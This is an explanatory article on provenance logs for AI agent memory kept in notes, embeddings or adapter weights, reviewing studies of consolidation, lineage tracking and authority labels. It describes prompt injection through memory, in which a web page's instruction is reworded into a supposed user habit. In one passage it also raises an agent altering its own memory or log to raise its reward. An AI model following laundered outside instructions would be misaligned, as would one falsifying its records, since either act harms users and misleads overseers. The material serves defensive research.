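# Provenance logs for agent memory held in embeddings or weights

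## How an agent's memory stops being readable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and keeps some state from one session to the next. The model works from the text in its context window, which is lost when a session ends, so developers give agents a memory. This memory may consist of plain-text notes, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text and help a program find similar ones), or changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). People can read only the notes directly. One proposed remedy is a provenance log, an append-only, human-readable record of what entered memory, when and from whom.

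*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it rereads the same README every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also reports that, on a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an agent with active memory with one that had only a long context window. Longer windows delay the problem, but as *Agent Memory* (2026) points out, long-running agents accumulate far more state than one context can hold, so they have to store, retrieve and update it across sessions.

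A store that only grows becomes slow and noisy, so agents use consolidation to turn many stored items into fewer, more general ones. An item is one unit of source material, such as a message, a document, a tool result or a note by the agent. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent replaces the three episodes with "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The new memory is shorter and covers cases that never came up, but it no longer records when the user made the corrections. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Remember* that such abstraction may erase the source of a fact, the uncertainty about it and any version that conflicted with it. Repeated summarising makes this worse. Du gives the hypothetical example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of summarising but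 has disappeared by the third.

For example, the owner of an accounts assistant might, in one session, let it pay invoices of up to $500 without asking. A later session contains an email from outside the firm that gives the limit as $900, and the assistant has also written itself a note that approvals slow work down. A consolidation step merges these items into one rule about paying invoices, and a training run later writes that rule into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.

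Until the training run, the owner can open the rule and correct it, even if its wording doesn't show that an outsider's email helped shape it.

### Five forms of memory

In the simplest form of agent memory, the agent writes text notes to a file or database, and the system later puts some of them back into the prompt.

Once there are thousands of notes, the system needs a way to choose among them, and most add an embedding index. A separate model turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and fetches the notes with the closest lists. People can't read these numbers, but they usually serve only to find the text, which the agent then reads. A system can also store embeddings directly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If the operator keeps only the embeddings and deletes the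 text, no readable version of the memory remains.

The third form of memory consists of the model's saved intermediate calculations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. Caching them means the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Han and colleagues treat this cache as working memory by default. It becomes long-term memory only if the system saves it and loads it in another session.

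The remaining two forms change the weights. An adapter leaves the original model frozen and adds a small trainable part, usually with a technique called LoRA. A full weight update changes the original weights.

| Form | Can a person read one memory? | Edit it? | Delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but summaries made from it remain |
| Text with an embedding index | The text, yes; the numbers, no | Yes, if the system then recomputes the embedding | Yes, with the same exception |
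| Stored internal states | No | No; the system must recompute them from the source text | Only by discarding the stored block that contains it |
| Adapter | No | Only by more training, which may alter other memories | Only by removing the whole adapter |
| Full weight update | No | Only by more training or direct editing of weights, with the same risk | Only by returning to an earlier copy of the model, which loses everything learned since |

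Han and colleagues rate support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs as strongest in external stores, and support for auditing and deletion as weakest in memory inside the model. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents* that weights have no tombstone, the marker a database leaves in place of a deleted record. External stores have a milder deletion problem, because deleting a note from an index leaves the summaries, embeddings and adapters that the agent has already derived from it.

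### What a training step does

A language model multiplies and adds its way from the text it receives to a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a program trains it on the sentence "Pay invoices up to $500 without asking". The program feeds in the sentence as far as the dollar sign and checks what probability the model gave to "500". From that it computes a loss, a number that is large when the probability was small. Calculus then yields, for each trainable weight, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss. The program moves every weight a little way in its own direction and goes on to the next example. With θ for all the trainable weights, ℓ for the loss on example t, and η for the size of the step:

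θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(θₜ₋₁)

One example therefore changes a very large number of weights slightly, and each weight accumulates changes from a very large number of examples. The final value of a weight is a running total that does not record the individual changes. Even if the change from one example were known, subtracting it would leave that example's influence on all later steps in place, because the size of each change depends on θₜ₋₁, and so on every example that came before.

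Adapters confine what an agent learns to a small set of added numbers. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A at rank 6 hold 48,000 between them. An operator can locate those 48,000 numbers and switch them off together, but the facts stored in them overlap just as they do in a full model.

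Some researchers treat particular weights as the place where a fact is stored. Han and colleagues describe ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods that rewrite an association by changing selected matrices in the middle of the network. But the old fact often remains in the model after the edit. Later work, cited in a fact-learning study discussed below, reversed over 70% of such edits by masking less than a tenth of the edited weights.

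### What agents use in late 2026

Deployed agents mostly keep their memory outside the model. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026) calls notes, wikis and skill files "the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge". The same post reports accuracy gains of 7 to 20 percentage points from training models to use their notes better, so Engram has no obvious reason to play down training. Du describes hybrid stores as the norm in production, typically text in the context window backed by a searchable archive. Common agent frameworks such as LangChain default to rolling summaries, according to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), so consolidation into text is already routine.

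Memory that is readable in principle may not be open to inspection. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) compares the storage behind six memory systems. One uses JSON files, one uses a local vector database, and one combines the two. The other three keep memories in a cloud service behind a proprietary interface, and the provider manages the embedding model.

Some systems are also moving towards plainer storage. The agent in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) sorts and revises its own memory as ordinary Markdown documents, while the surrounding software preserves the source evidence. That software checks that references to evidence are valid, but cannot guarantee that a summary is correct or complete. Stronger models may also need fewer notes. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files,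 while a newer one got much further with only 10, which a person could read in an afternoon.

Weights, by contrast, have mostly stayed fixed while a model is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) stated that deployed models do not learn from their conversations with users, and that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Developers train new versions on user feedback, but they do this in separate phases and test the new versions before release.

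*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, June 2026) introduces TMEM, a research system that goes further by training an adapter in the middle of a task. When the working text exceeds a set length, the system prompts the agent to write question-and-answer pairs about the session so far. Everything the adapter is about to be trained on therefore exists briefly as readable text. The system then trains the adapter on those pairs, clears the working text and carries no written memory forward.

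*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for an agent that plays Minecraft. It first stores successful attempts, and failures paired with their corrections, in an external archive. It then uses a scoring rule to choose which skills to train into three separate adapters, one each for crafting, gathering and combat. Guo and colleagues warn that agents of this kind may be harder to inspect, and ask for clear logs of which experiences were used to train the adapters.

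### How well memory in weights works

Writing single facts into a model's weights works poorly so far. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and wrote twenty of them into a small open model, Qwen3-4B, one after another. They trained a separate adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before training the next. They then asked new questions about the first nineteen facts. The model answered 1% correctly when each fact had been trained as the same statement repeated in two formats, and 46% when each had been trained as 24 varied examples (rewordings, questions and small scenarios). A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%. The original model reached 91% when the fact was placed in the prompt, though under more lenient grading.

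In a separate test, the researchers wrote one fact into the weights and then ten more. Accuracy on the first fact depended on how they trained the later ones. It fell to between 8% and 9% when they used repeated statements, however carefully they had taught the first fact, but stayed between 44% and 48% when they used varied examples. Whatever an agent learns next, even on unrelated subjects, can therefore degrade a memory held in weights.

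The model may also still hold facts it can no longer state. O'Neill and colleagues took 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, and measured how probable it still found a plain statement of that fact. The original training had raised this probability, and a median of 69% of the increase remained. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. So if the accounts assistant doesn't mention the $900 figure when its owner asks about it, that is weak evidence that the figure has left the weights. The researchers say their evidence is indirect, because they tested only one sentence per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. Their facts also contradicted what the model already knew, which makes them unusually hard to learn. The first version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), concluded more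 bluntly that context, not the weights, is the reliable channel for facts that must survive later writes.

Results are better on whole tasks. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, TMEM scored 41.2 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, against 36.5 for running summaries and 29.2 for retrieval, all with the same 4-billion-parameter model. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, TMEM and retrieval both scored 25.7 on that measure. Much of TMEM's performance depended on the question-and-answer pairs. When Ren and colleagues trained on the raw transcript instead, the LongMemEval-S score dropped to 10.4.

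PEAM completed 69.7% of its Minecraft trials, compared with 54.5% for Voyager, an agent that looks up stored skills. The difference is only five trials in 33, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The reduction in text is clearer, with about 4,600 tokens per task instead of 31,200. Keeping the adapters separate also prevented measurable forgetting of crafting skills as the agent learned gathering and combat, whereas a single shared adapter lost 32.4% of its early performance and full retraining lost 78.5%. Separate adapters also help an auditor narrow down where a habit is stored. A crafting habit has to be in the crafting adapter or the base model, although nobody can say where inside.

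The strongest case for storing memory in weights concerns lasting goals. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (Han, 2026) used artificial streams of 200 events per user that mixed reminders of a lasting goal with distractions, passing requests for the opposite, and another user's preferences. Its method, EVAF, scores each event by how much it surprises the model and how close it is to the user's known goals. It trains an adapter only on events that score high on both, which meant two or three training updates per stream. Retrieval answered questions about recent facts with 96% to 97% accuracy, while the adapter did no better than chance. The adapter did better on tests of whether the agent still acted on the lasting goal, scoring 0.83 and 0.90 on two small models, compared with about 0.40 on both for retrieval. The retrieval system fetched only the three most similar events, so a better one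 might close some of that gap.

If the finding holds, it is a problem for anyone who wants readable memory. A spending limit is this kind of standing constraint, and the form of memory that kept such constraints in force was the one nobody can read. It was also sensitive to training settings. On a larger model, Mistral-7B, Han's selection rule did worse than picking events at random (0.36 against 0.69) until Han reduced the number of training steps per update. With a single step, the goal score rose to 0.92, but the score for leakage from the other user's preferences reached its maximum.

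The adapter also did not learn to discard outdated memories. Han tested it on Memora, a public set of event streams in which facts change, and it avoided stale memories in 95 of 222 cases, compared with 91 for the same model without memory training.

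## The argument for keeping a record, and the case for text alone

Nobody can read a spending limit off an adapter's numbers. But the emails and notes behind the adapter were readable before the training run, and someone could have kept them. The argument for a provenance log builds on this, and it has four premises:

1. Some agent memory will move into embeddings or weights.
2. The source items are readable when they are written.
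3. Operators can keep a complete and honest record of those items.
4. Knowing what went in tells overseers something useful about what the agent will do.

If all four are true, an operator whose agent learns in an unreadable form should log each item before the agent embeds it or trains on it.

### Evidence for the premises

The move away from text is a forecast. It would be confirmed by products that update weights separately for each user, or by a lasting performance gap between agents that train on their experience and agents that only take notes. The deployed examples are narrow so far. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that the coding-assistant company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day. But Tab only completes short pieces of code, and as Letta points out in *Continual learning*, this training improves one model for everybody, so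 no individual agent learns from its own experience.

A log has some value even if memory stays in text, because it would let the owner of the accounts assistant trace the merged invoice rule back to the outside email.

An auditor can check whether a system's source items are readable by looking at what enters the training step. TMEM's question-and-answer pairs would be readable. Household robots are a harder case. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, expects raw video to be too bulky to store and search, so robots will probably keep compressed versions that people can consult only through summaries or questions.

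Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and gives each one a numerical reward, so a log that kept the transcripts but dropped the rewards would not show which attempts the training encouraged. There may also be too much to read. One respondent in *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), a small survey of AI safety researchers, warned that agents might produce so much text that human review becomes nearly impossible.

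An auditor could test whether a log is complete by planting marked items in every channel that feeds the agent, such as email, tool results and notes from other agents, and counting how many reach the log. Whether the entries are truthful depends mostly on who can write to the log. DeChant describes an agent whose reward depends on results that it reports from its own memory. Such an agent may find it easier to raise its reward by altering the memory than by doing better work. An agent that keeps its own provenance log could have the same incentive to alter it.

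The premise about usefulness is the hardest to establish. A direct test would give one group of overseers the log and another only the agent's past behaviour, then ask both to predict what the agent will do in new situations. A hypothetical example from DeChant suggests how the first group could go wrong. A household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake cookies, it tries to do the same, without understanding that the owner had asked permission to go in. A log entry for the first visit could be accurate without showing what lesson the robot drew from it. Researchers have also trained models that picked up traits no reader could find in the training text.

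In a weaker version of the premise, the record only has to help explain behaviour afterwards. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race, a software company that retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. It's unclear who should be liable. A log of what each of them fed into the model would be evidence in that dispute, even if nobody reading it beforehand could have predicted the outcome.

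### Who has asked for records

DeChant's paper, from January 2025, concerns episodic memory, meaning an agent's memory of particular events it took part in. It proposes four principles:

- **Interpretable.** People should be able to understand memories, either directly, as text or images, or indirectly, through accurate summaries and answers to questions such as whether the agent has ever done a certain thing.
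- **Editable by users.** Users should be able to add memories and to delete the memory of a particular episode.
- **Detachable.** Memories should be in a format that users can separate cleanly from the rest of the system.
- **Not editable by the agent.** Once the system has created a memory, the agent should not add to it, change it or delete it.

These principles apply to the memory itself, not to a separate provenance log. An adapter fails the first principle however good its log is, because it can be detached only as a whole. DeChant accepts that an agent with cleanly separable memories may not be able to use them in all the ways people do, since human memories seem to be spread over many parts of the brain.

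DeChant also notes some tension between letting users edit memories and forbidding agents to. In practice, an agent that runs with its owner's permissions can usually delete whatever its owner can. The ban on editing also conflicts with routine consolidation. An append-only log would let the agent rewrite its working memory while the original items stay intact somewhere it can't reach, but it would also keep items that a user wanted to delete.

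In their October 2026 survey of memory methods, Han and colleagues make the most explicit request for a record beside the weights. Where safety or privacy is at stake, they recommend pairing memory inside the model with external provenance records, logs of edits, and tests of whether an update changed only the behaviour it was meant to change. They would also store each memory's source, time, confidence, permissions, access history and deletion status separately from its content. This advice comes at the end of a review and is not based on an experiment. Guo and colleagues make a similar request for agents like their Minecraft player.

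On the legal side, Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring and perhaps for inspecting each user's copy of a model. Some rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply according to the computing power used in training. Training compute becomes a poor guide to capability if models keep learning after release, and an audit before release won't cover what a model later learns in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory. Wilf-Townsend doesn't propose a provenance log, but an inspector could ask to see one. He also warns that monitoring individual copies could raise privacy concerns, which would apply to a log full of users' messages.

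### The case for keeping memory in text

Overseers would need a log far less if agents kept what they learn in text. Subramani, Arike and colleagues prefer this approach in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of six posts that began in June 2026. They use "continual learning" for any persistent update to an agent during deployment, so the term covers adding a line to a notes file as well as changing the weights.

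The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, classifies updates by whether people can read what the agent learned (legible or inscrutable) and by whether the updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested before release (unbounded or bounded). Both are matters of degree, and the post allows that some weight updates might be interpretable. The risks are much worse when updates are both inscrutable and unbounded.

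Being legible and being bounded are separate properties. An adapter trained under a strict limit on how far it may shift the model's outputs would be bounded but inscrutable. Months of unreviewed notes could be legible and still lead an agent far from its tested behaviour. A provenance log makes the material behind an update readable, but the update itself stays inscrutable, and the log doesn't limit how far the agent drifts.

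Text memory has practical advantages over a log. An overseer can search the file for a changed goal, or delete the memories if the agent has drifted too far. A filter can check what the agent retained, not just what it saw. Text memory also leaves the model's safety training unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this training is in the same weights that continual learning would update, so a model that can forget old skills could also forget to refuse harmful requests.

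Text is riskier in one respect, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files can copy them and start another agent with the same personality and goals, without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about goals spreading through shared memories that nobody can read.

They also think that the choice between text and weights may depend on which gets established first. Once agents learn mainly through text, developers will build software that assumes text memories, find ways for several agents to share them, and use them to track down bugs. Moving to weights would then mean giving all of that up, so developers would switch only if a weight-based method were much better. They cite as a precedent chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Developers find readable reasoning useful for business as well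 as safety, so an unreadable alternative now has to offer a larger gain than it once would have.

This is a plausible account of switching costs, but it doesn't show that they would be large enough. The nine researchers whose answers appear in *Perspectives on continual learning* were generally sceptical about steering the field towards safer methods. One argued that a method either works better or it doesn't, and that with so many people looking for a better one, a few safety researchers are unlikely to make a difference. The nine were commenting on an early draft of the series, which later changed its specific proposals. Subramani and colleagues themselves concede that agents limited to text might be outcompeted. They expect developers of open models to release agents with unbounded updates at some point, which could push companies to do the same if those agents are much more capable.

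### Whether notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by the pseudonymous writer HunterJay, makes the fullest case that notes are enough. After each task, the agent writes short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up on disk. In HunterJay's rough calculation, which uses invented numbers, the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the agent does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them.

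HunterJay thinks this works only moderately well today because such notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't, and put that in as few words as possible. Developers could train it to do this by giving the notes to a new copy, scoring the copy on further tasks, and penalising long notes. But HunterJay admits that this training might produce very dense notes that people would find hard to read. Text memory would then lose some of the legibility that made it attractive.

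Several commentators made similar forecasts in early 2026. In February, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. He was right about the form of learning, since deployed agents learn mainly through notes, but people still dispute whether notes are good enough.

The strongest objection comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and concerns what he calls open-ended continual learning. He means something like what humans have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, with no outside help. He doubts that language models can do this. If they can, he argues, they will have to keep updating their weights, because a context window alone can't hold centuries of new ideas.

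In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer removes all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data, trains the model, and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't directly cover. To produce each token, a model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass the later layers can't send anything back to the earlier ones. The concepts of linear algebra also build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks there are more such steps than one pass can handle. A human student learns over weeks, so yesterday's new concept is familiar today. The model's weights stay the same, so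 it has to work through the concepts from the beginning for every token.

A commenter replied that writing notes removes the limit, because the model can write down what its last layers compute and process that text through its first layers on the next pass. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of textbook, which the model must still interpret with the same unchanged weights. They disagreed about whether any text could explain a deeply layered idea to a model in a single pass. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations suited to themselves, and that automating AI research might not need ideas as new as a whole branch of mathematics. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment. He also cited weaknesses of the models of the time, but such evidence goes out of date quickly.

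Even if Byrnes is right, his argument gives the accounts assistant no reason to store anything in weights. Its original training covered invoices and spending limits, and it only needs to be told which limit applies. The argument matters for agents that do original research. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. Outsiders would then be least able to inspect the agents that most need a provenance log.

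### Mixed memory

Most people in this debate expect some combination of text and weights. Subramani and colleagues prefer text and want to shift the balance towards it, but they see a strong case that some kinds of learning need weight updates. They expect some memories to be more efficient as text and others as weights. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) also argues for combining learning in weights with learning in context.

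How easily an operator could log a mixed system depends on what its weight updates are computed from. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, a method from February 2026 that another commenter raised against Byrnes, uses a separately trained network to turn a document directly into an adapter, so the log can simply keep the document. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has suggested a method that would be harder to log. At the end of a session, a system would convert the model's cached keys and values into a small change to its weights, then check the new model against the old one. The cached keys and values are numbers, so the log would have to keep the text the model was reading when it computed them.

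In Engram's experiments, one agent writes the notes, and training changes only the weights of a second agent, which reads them. Training therefore doesn't push the notes towards the dense, private wording that HunterJay describes. The second agent appears to learn a general skill, such as knowing which notes to open and when to check them against the original documents. It still did better than an untrained model after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. A log of the notes alone would not capture that skill, so the operator would also have to record the practice tasks, the agent's attempts at them and the reward for each attempt.

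## Recording origins through summarising, merging and embedding

The accounts assistant merges three items into its invoice rule before it trains on that rule. A log of only the training run would contain the rule but nothing about the outside email behind it. Operators therefore have to start the record when items enter memory and continue it through every later summary, merge and embedding.

### The fields of a log entry

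Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a record that their system, MemLineage, attaches to every entry in an agent's memory. Its main fields are:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the entry |
| Content | The text of the memory |
| Writer | The user, a named agent, a tool or an external source |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data from which the entry descends |
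| Context hash | A fingerprint of the model's prompt at the moment of writing |
| Trust level | 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted entries, 3 for external |
| Parents | The identifiers of the entries behind this one, each with a weight between 0 and 1 |
| Time | When the writer added the entry |
| Signature | A code that covers all the other fields and that only the writer's private key can produce |

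A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. An auditor can use the hash to check that an email on file is the one that entered memory. But nobody can turn a hash back into the email, so the operator has to keep the email as well. Otherwise an auditor could tell from the log that something entered memory, but not what it was.

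MemLineage makes its log append-only with a structure called a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. If someone later alters an old entry, the root no longer matches the copy that an auditor kept. To delete an entry, the operator's software adds a tombstone that names the entry and gives a reason, and the entry's original hash stays in the tree. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds in Ouyang and Hou's tests, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

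*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) requires only three things of each memory: the kind of source it came from, a creation time that can't change, and a pointer to the evidence.

A signature can't replace the pointer or the list of parents, because it shows who wrote an entry, not where its contents came from. The assistant wrote the merged invoice rule, so its signature would be valid even if the rule's figure came from a stranger's email.

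### Why lineage is a graph

Lineage has to be a graph rather than a list, because one memory can come from several items and one item can feed several memories. The invoice rule has three parents, for example, and the outside email might also feed a separate entry with the supplier's contact details. The graph has a point for each entry and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. The arrows never form a loop, because a parent has to exist before its child does. An auditor can follow them backwards from the invoice rule to find its sources, or forwards from the email to find everything it may have affected.

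MemLineage draws an arrow between two entries whenever one was in the model's context as it wrote the other. The arrow shows only that the first entry could have influenced the second. Wang and colleagues, who build on PROV-DM, a 2013 web standard for provenance, separate influence from support, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. If an outsider's email led the assistant to record a $900 spending limit, the email influenced that rule but doesn't justify it, since an outsider has no right to set the firm's limit. Wang and colleagues would use different kinds of arrow for the two relations. Where the record shows only that content could have flowed from one entry to another, they mark the link as a candidate.

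### How consolidation loses origins

The agent software OpenClaw consolidates memories in a background step called "dreaming". OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan*, accepted on 25 August 2026, explains how this step loses the link between memories and their sources. The software has the session's identifier at every memory write, but stores it only in file paths, line prefixes and the headings of daily notes, not in its own database column. Dreaming then merges and rewrites entries from different sessions. After one such cycle, no program can reliably trace a memory's text back to the sessions it came from.

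Even a system that stores this information can lose it in a merge. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, November 2026) describes a memory pipeline that IBM uses in its agent products. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently next time. In one test, 147 tasks produced 290 lessons, which the pipeline consolidated into 191 guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it, and the software can use this count to decide which guidelines to show the agent.

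The support count went wrong in two ways. An earlier version of the merging code rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the support count and a tag that another team relied on. The code also counted a lesson twice whenever the model repeated the lesson's number within a merge. An automated code reviewer noticed the double counting before any person did.

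IBM's team now enforces a rule that the support counts must add up to the number of original lessons. If the model leaves a lesson out of its merges, the code carries that lesson through unchanged. This check would catch a lost or duplicated lesson, but not a lesson credited to the wrong guideline, because the total would still be 290. A high count also doesn't make a guideline correct. One well-supported guideline was to keep loading pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page.

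Other systems check merged text carefully, but not for whether it records where its facts came from. The merging prompt in *MEMOIR* (2026) instructs the model to preserve every unique fact and to keep both sides of any conflict. The software accepts the result only if at least 60% of the votes from a panel of model judges rate it lossless, at least 45% of the original content words survive, and the new text is at least a tenth shorter than the old. A merged invoice rule could pass all three tests without any mention of who supplied each figure.

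Zhu and Wu compare their own system with ten others. By their account, Mem0 loses provenance when it overwrites a fact, Memobase deletes its source messages after processing them, and Mastra's memory keeps no trail after it rewrites its log. Zep keeps links to its source episodes, and ByteRover keeps a record for each entry. Zhu and Wu work for a competitor, but their comparison fits a wider survey, cited in *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026), which found that compaction often erases lineage.

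### When an outside claim looks like the user's own

Losing an origin is worse when the new wording suggests a different one. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this provenance laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their example, a web page contains the words "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup", and the agent's consolidation step stores "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". In a later task, the agent follows this memory as if it were the user's own habit. A filter that searches memory for suspicious commands will find little, because the model has reworded them.

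Xu and colleagues prompted six small open models to write memories without asking them to track sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a public test of agents under attack, between 96% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or as something the user had approved. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the memories misrepresented their origins in this way, but the agent carried out the unauthorised action in only 8% of cases. An agent can therefore behave well in a test and still hold memories with false origins.

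Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested stronger models. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from a source without the authority to make it, such as a third-party report. They then ran seven consolidation prompts, most adapted from widely used memory systems, on seven models.

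In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims became memories that the agent could treat as authorised. The remaining combination avoided this only because it kept none of them. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their source or uncertainty intact, and kept 17.8% without it. About two-thirds of the claims they kept had therefore lost this information. The share of all claims kept without it ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-5.5 also kept far fewer of the claims.

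When Zhan and colleagues marked a claim as one to keep, the proportion of claims that lost their limits rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the model to preserve who made the claim, how certain that source was and whether the user had endorsed it.

They then gave agents the memories directly and measured how often the agents acted on them.

| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted when authorised |
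|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given the claim alone, agents acted about equally often in both cases. Putting the source into the sentence made only a modest difference, but a separate label made a large one. This is good evidence for recording origins as data, outside the text that a model rewrites. The labels in the table were correct by design. In a further test, a model worked out each label from the conversation when the memory was first written. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while authorised ones went from 139 to 140.

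### The union rule

OpenClaw's plan is to store origins in a database table, with one row for each session that contributed to a memory. The row gives the memory's key, the agent, the session, the time, and one of four classes of origin: owner, agent, untrusted or system. When entries merge, the new entry inherits every row of every parent. In symbols, if memory m comes from parents p₁ to pₖ and O stands for an origin set:

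O(m) = O(p₁) ∪ O(p₂) ∪ … ∪ O(pₖ)

The plan requires ordinary code to do this, and never the model. A merge works as follows:

1. The model receives the candidate entries and returns the new text, along with the keys of the earlier entries it used and a word for what it did (added, merged or superseded).
2. For a merge, the code looks up the parents' rows and copies them all to the new entry's key. If two parents share a session, the new entry lists it once.
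3. The code removes rows for any key that no live entry uses.

Suppose the accounts assistant's three items come from three sessions, and a later round merges the invoice rule with a reminder about due dates.

| Memory | Parents | Origin set |
|---|---|---|
| A. Owner's message: pay up to $500 without asking | None | Session 1 (owner) |
| B. Outside email: the limit is $900 | None | Session 2 (untrusted) |
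| C. Assistant's note: approvals slow work down | None | Session 3 (agent) |
| D. Invoice rule | A, B, C | Sessions 1, 2, 3 |
| E. Owner's reminder: pay suppliers within 30 days | None | Session 4 (owner) |
| F. Payment guide | D, E | Sessions 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The payment guide may never mention the email, but its origin set still includes session 2. The owner can therefore see that untrusted material could have reached the guide, and OpenClaw's purge command can find the guide by starting from that session.

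The rule lists too many origins, however, because it includes every parent whether or not that parent affected the result. If the amount in the invoice rule is $500, the email's figure had no effect on it, but if the amount is $900, the rule's most important number came from the email. The origin set is the same in both cases, so the owner can use it to rule out sessions but not to find which of the remaining ones mattered. The set also never shrinks. If each round of consolidation merges three entries with separate origins, a memory has 81 origins after four rounds, and a warning that one of them is untrusted becomes much less informative.

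Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of acting on an over-inclusive record by giving each memory the least permissive label of any source in the batch being consolidated. Unauthorised and authorised actions both fell to 5.1%, and six of the seven models almost stopped acting. This is a harsher test than the union rule would face, because a batch contains many messages unrelated to a given memory, but a union that has grown over several rounds would be nearly as over-inclusive.

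The plan also leaves some gaps. The code still relies on the model to list the entries it merged, so if the model omits the email, the code will omit session 2. An operator could avoid this by counting every entry the model saw, but that would make the record even more over-inclusive. The table holds only one row per session for each memory, so if the owner gave an instruction and the assistant read the email in the same session, both would share a single class of origin. An agent can also edit its memory files directly, and for such edits OpenClaw can identify the file and the session but not the lines affected. Finally, the code removes old rows as it goes, so the table preserves the current origin set but not its lineage, the chain of merges that produced it. An append-only provenance log would have to keep those rows.

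Recording origins for each claim within a memory can reduce over-inclusion. Xu and colleagues do this in their defence, which gives a claim no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. In the invoice rule, a $900 limit would depend on the email, while the remark about approvals would depend on the assistant's note. The defence finds a claim's sources through stored pointers, or by matching details such as account numbers and web addresses. If the match is ambiguous, it keeps all the candidate sources and applies the lowest trust among them.

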